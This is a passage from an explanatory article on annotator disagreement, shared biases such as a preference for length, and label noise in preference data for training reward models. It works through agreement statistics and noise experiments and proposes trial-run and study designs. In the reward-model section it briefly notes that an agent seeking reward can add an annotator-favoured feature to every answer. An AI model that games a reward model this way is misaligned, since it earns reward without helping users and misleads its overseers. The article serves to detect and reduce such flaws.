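This gives an error rate of about 16%. (A rate of 84% also solves the equation, because two people who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right.) The majority vote of three such annotators is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 7%.

Now suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, the longer answer is worse but looks more thorough, so every annotator prefers it. On the other pairs, the annotators still err independently.

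| | Independent errors only | With the shared preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 73% | 78% |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One annotator is wrong | 16% | 33% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 7% | 26% |
| A majority of 101 is wrong | Almost never | 20% |

Agreement has gone up even though each annotator is wrong twice as often, and adding more votes cannot reduce the error rate below 20%. A company that chose annotators or instructions by kappa alone would choose the worse data.

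Kappa can also be low when people nearly always give the same verdict. In the first round of *WarBias*, annotators agreed 83.4% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, was only 0.03. About 90.5% of their verdicts were "accept", and two people accepting at random at that rate would agree about 83% of the time. A third statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and was 0.80 on the same data. The engineer should report raw agreement and the share of each verdict next to any chance-corrected statistic.

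Dropping disputed items raises measured agreement without improving anyone's judgment. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a collection of preference data, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not reach a consensus, and reported an alpha of 0.701. Such data may suit a test that needs clear answers, but a chatbot trained on it would have no guidance on questions that divide people.

### Noise, shared bias and differences in values

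The engineer can detect a shared preference for length by splitting the known-answer pairs into those where the longer answer is right and those where the shorter one is, then comparing the error rates. If both kinds were equally common in the example above, annotators would be wrong about 16% of the time when the longer answer was right and 50% of the time when the shorter one was. Random error would give similar rates for both. The same test works for politeness or a confident tone, but the engineer has to suspect the feature first.

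| | Random error | Shared bias | Difference in values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, asked again | Often changes the answer | Repeats it | Repeats it |
| Other people | Make different mistakes | Make the same mistake | Give answers that follow their own standards |
| After seeing the relevant facts | Corrects the answer | May correct it | Stands by it |
| Remedy | More votes, clearer pages, breaks | A different display, question or group of people | Keep the answers separate and decide openly whose should count |

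Asking annotators to review their own work helps separate mistakes from opinions. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses data in which people later judged whether their earlier label and explanation made sense. It counts a label as an error only if the person who gave it rejects it. Two experts who labeled faulty arguments for *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) discussed every disagreement, corrected labels that were wrong through inattention, and kept both labels when there were good arguments for each. Jafari and colleagues found only through interviews that the psychiatrists in their mental health study were applying different standards.

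Some apparent differences in annotators' values come from ambiguous wording in the question. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Each will answer consistently, so repeating items won't reveal the problem, but asking about each quality separately can.

### How much noise a reward model tolerates

Random errors shrink the reward differences that a reward model learns, but usually preserve the ranking of the answers. Suppose careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time. The logistic formula turns this into a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points of reward. If 16% of these preferences are then reversed at random, A wins only 77% of the comparisons and its lead drops to 1.2. A would stay ahead until half the preferences were reversed.

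When annotators share a bias, the reward model learns to score equally good answers differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a bias that shifts preference between two such answers from 50% to 53%. The reward model would then score the answer with the feature annotators favor higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. An agent seeking reward can then add that feature to every answer. In a simulation in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), raters who consistently scored too high or too low, or used only part of the scale, did more damage than raters who made random errors.

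Wu measured the effect of random errors by swapping labels in Anthropic's 2022 dataset and training two small reward models. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16% halved the preferred answer's average lead in the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it in the larger one. The arithmetic above explains how the lead can shrink so much while accuracy hardly changes.

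Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the models' picks improved on a random choice, and with 50% swapped they were no better than random. But even the models trained with 50% swapped gave their picks higher scores as they had more answers to choose from, so a rising reward is not evidence that the labels were good.

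Errors on close pairs did more harm than errors on clear ones. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the data became almost useless. This result probably overstates the danger, because Wu reversed all of these labels, whereas people who were guessing would get about half of them right.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a larger model that learns from seven-point labels, which record how strongly someone prefers an answer. It reports that the model's score on a standard test fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. The percentages of random labels aren't comparable with Wu's, because a random label on a seven-point scale favors the wrong answer only three times in seven. When half the labels are random, about 21% of all labels favor the wrong answer. The same experiments include a "systematic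 shift", but it moved labels up and down equally often, so it doesn't show how a shared bias would affect the model.

Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons may tolerate less label noise than methods that train a separate reward model first. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), two direct methods, DPO and SimPO, got worse quickly as more labels were flipped, while versions designed for noisy labels were less affected.

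It is hard to say how close real datasets are to these limits. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic error finder on five public datasets and estimated error rates from 1.4% to 47.8%. The estimate for Anthropic's dataset, which Wu treated as the clean starting point, was 39%. The tool flags labels that look unlikely given the rest of the data, and some of these can be honest minority opinions rather than mistakes.

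Some of what engineers call noise can't be random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's comparisons of a simulated robot hand turning a pen contradicted the programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Random guessing would produce about 50% disagreement over many comparisons. People may have judged something that the reward leaves out, or the clips may have misled them. Engineers should watch some of the disputed clips before buying more labels.

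### The trial run

The manufacturer can now train a reward model on its pilot comparisons and have it choose among, say, 16 answers from an existing chatbot. This takes much less compute than training the chatbot itself. Technicians who took no part in the annotation then check the chosen answers and some randomly drawn ones against the manual, without knowing which are which. It is even better to have owners try the advice and report whether it worked.

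If the chosen answers are no better than the random ones, buying another 19,000 comparisons of the same kind would probably waste money. If they are better, the engineer can swap a further 10% of the labels and train again. A large drop in the quality of the chosen answers would suggest that the data can't tolerate many more errors. The engineer should also have the reward model choose from a few hundred answers, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that the model scores highly. Full training can still reveal faults that the trial missed, because the chatbot will learn to write answers that the old one never produced.

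### What the existing user studies can support

Much of the advice on collecting feedback rests on small studies. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers robots that learn from people they work with. It screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies, all of which had real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot.

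Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants. According to the review, the participants in five larger studies did not represent the people who would use the robots. Eight studies counted how much feedback people gave, but only two examined whether it was correct. Five measured satisfaction, usually with the SUS, and five measured workload, usually with NASA-TLX. Only one measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt. The reviewers searched a single database and left out studies that looked at only one side of the interaction, so other evidence may exist.

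Small studies can find problems with a design, but they rarely show which of two designs is better. With 12 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large for a change to an interface. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group. Having everyone try both designs in random order reduces the number of people needed, but they may carry habits from the first design over to the second.

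A convincing study would recruit future users, assign them to designs at random, and name its main measure in advance. It would include repeated items and items with known answers, and train a separate agent on each person's feedback, because pooling the feedback would hide how much results vary between people. Other people would then judge those agents on the real task without knowing which design had produced them. For a household robot, the study would also need to last for months.
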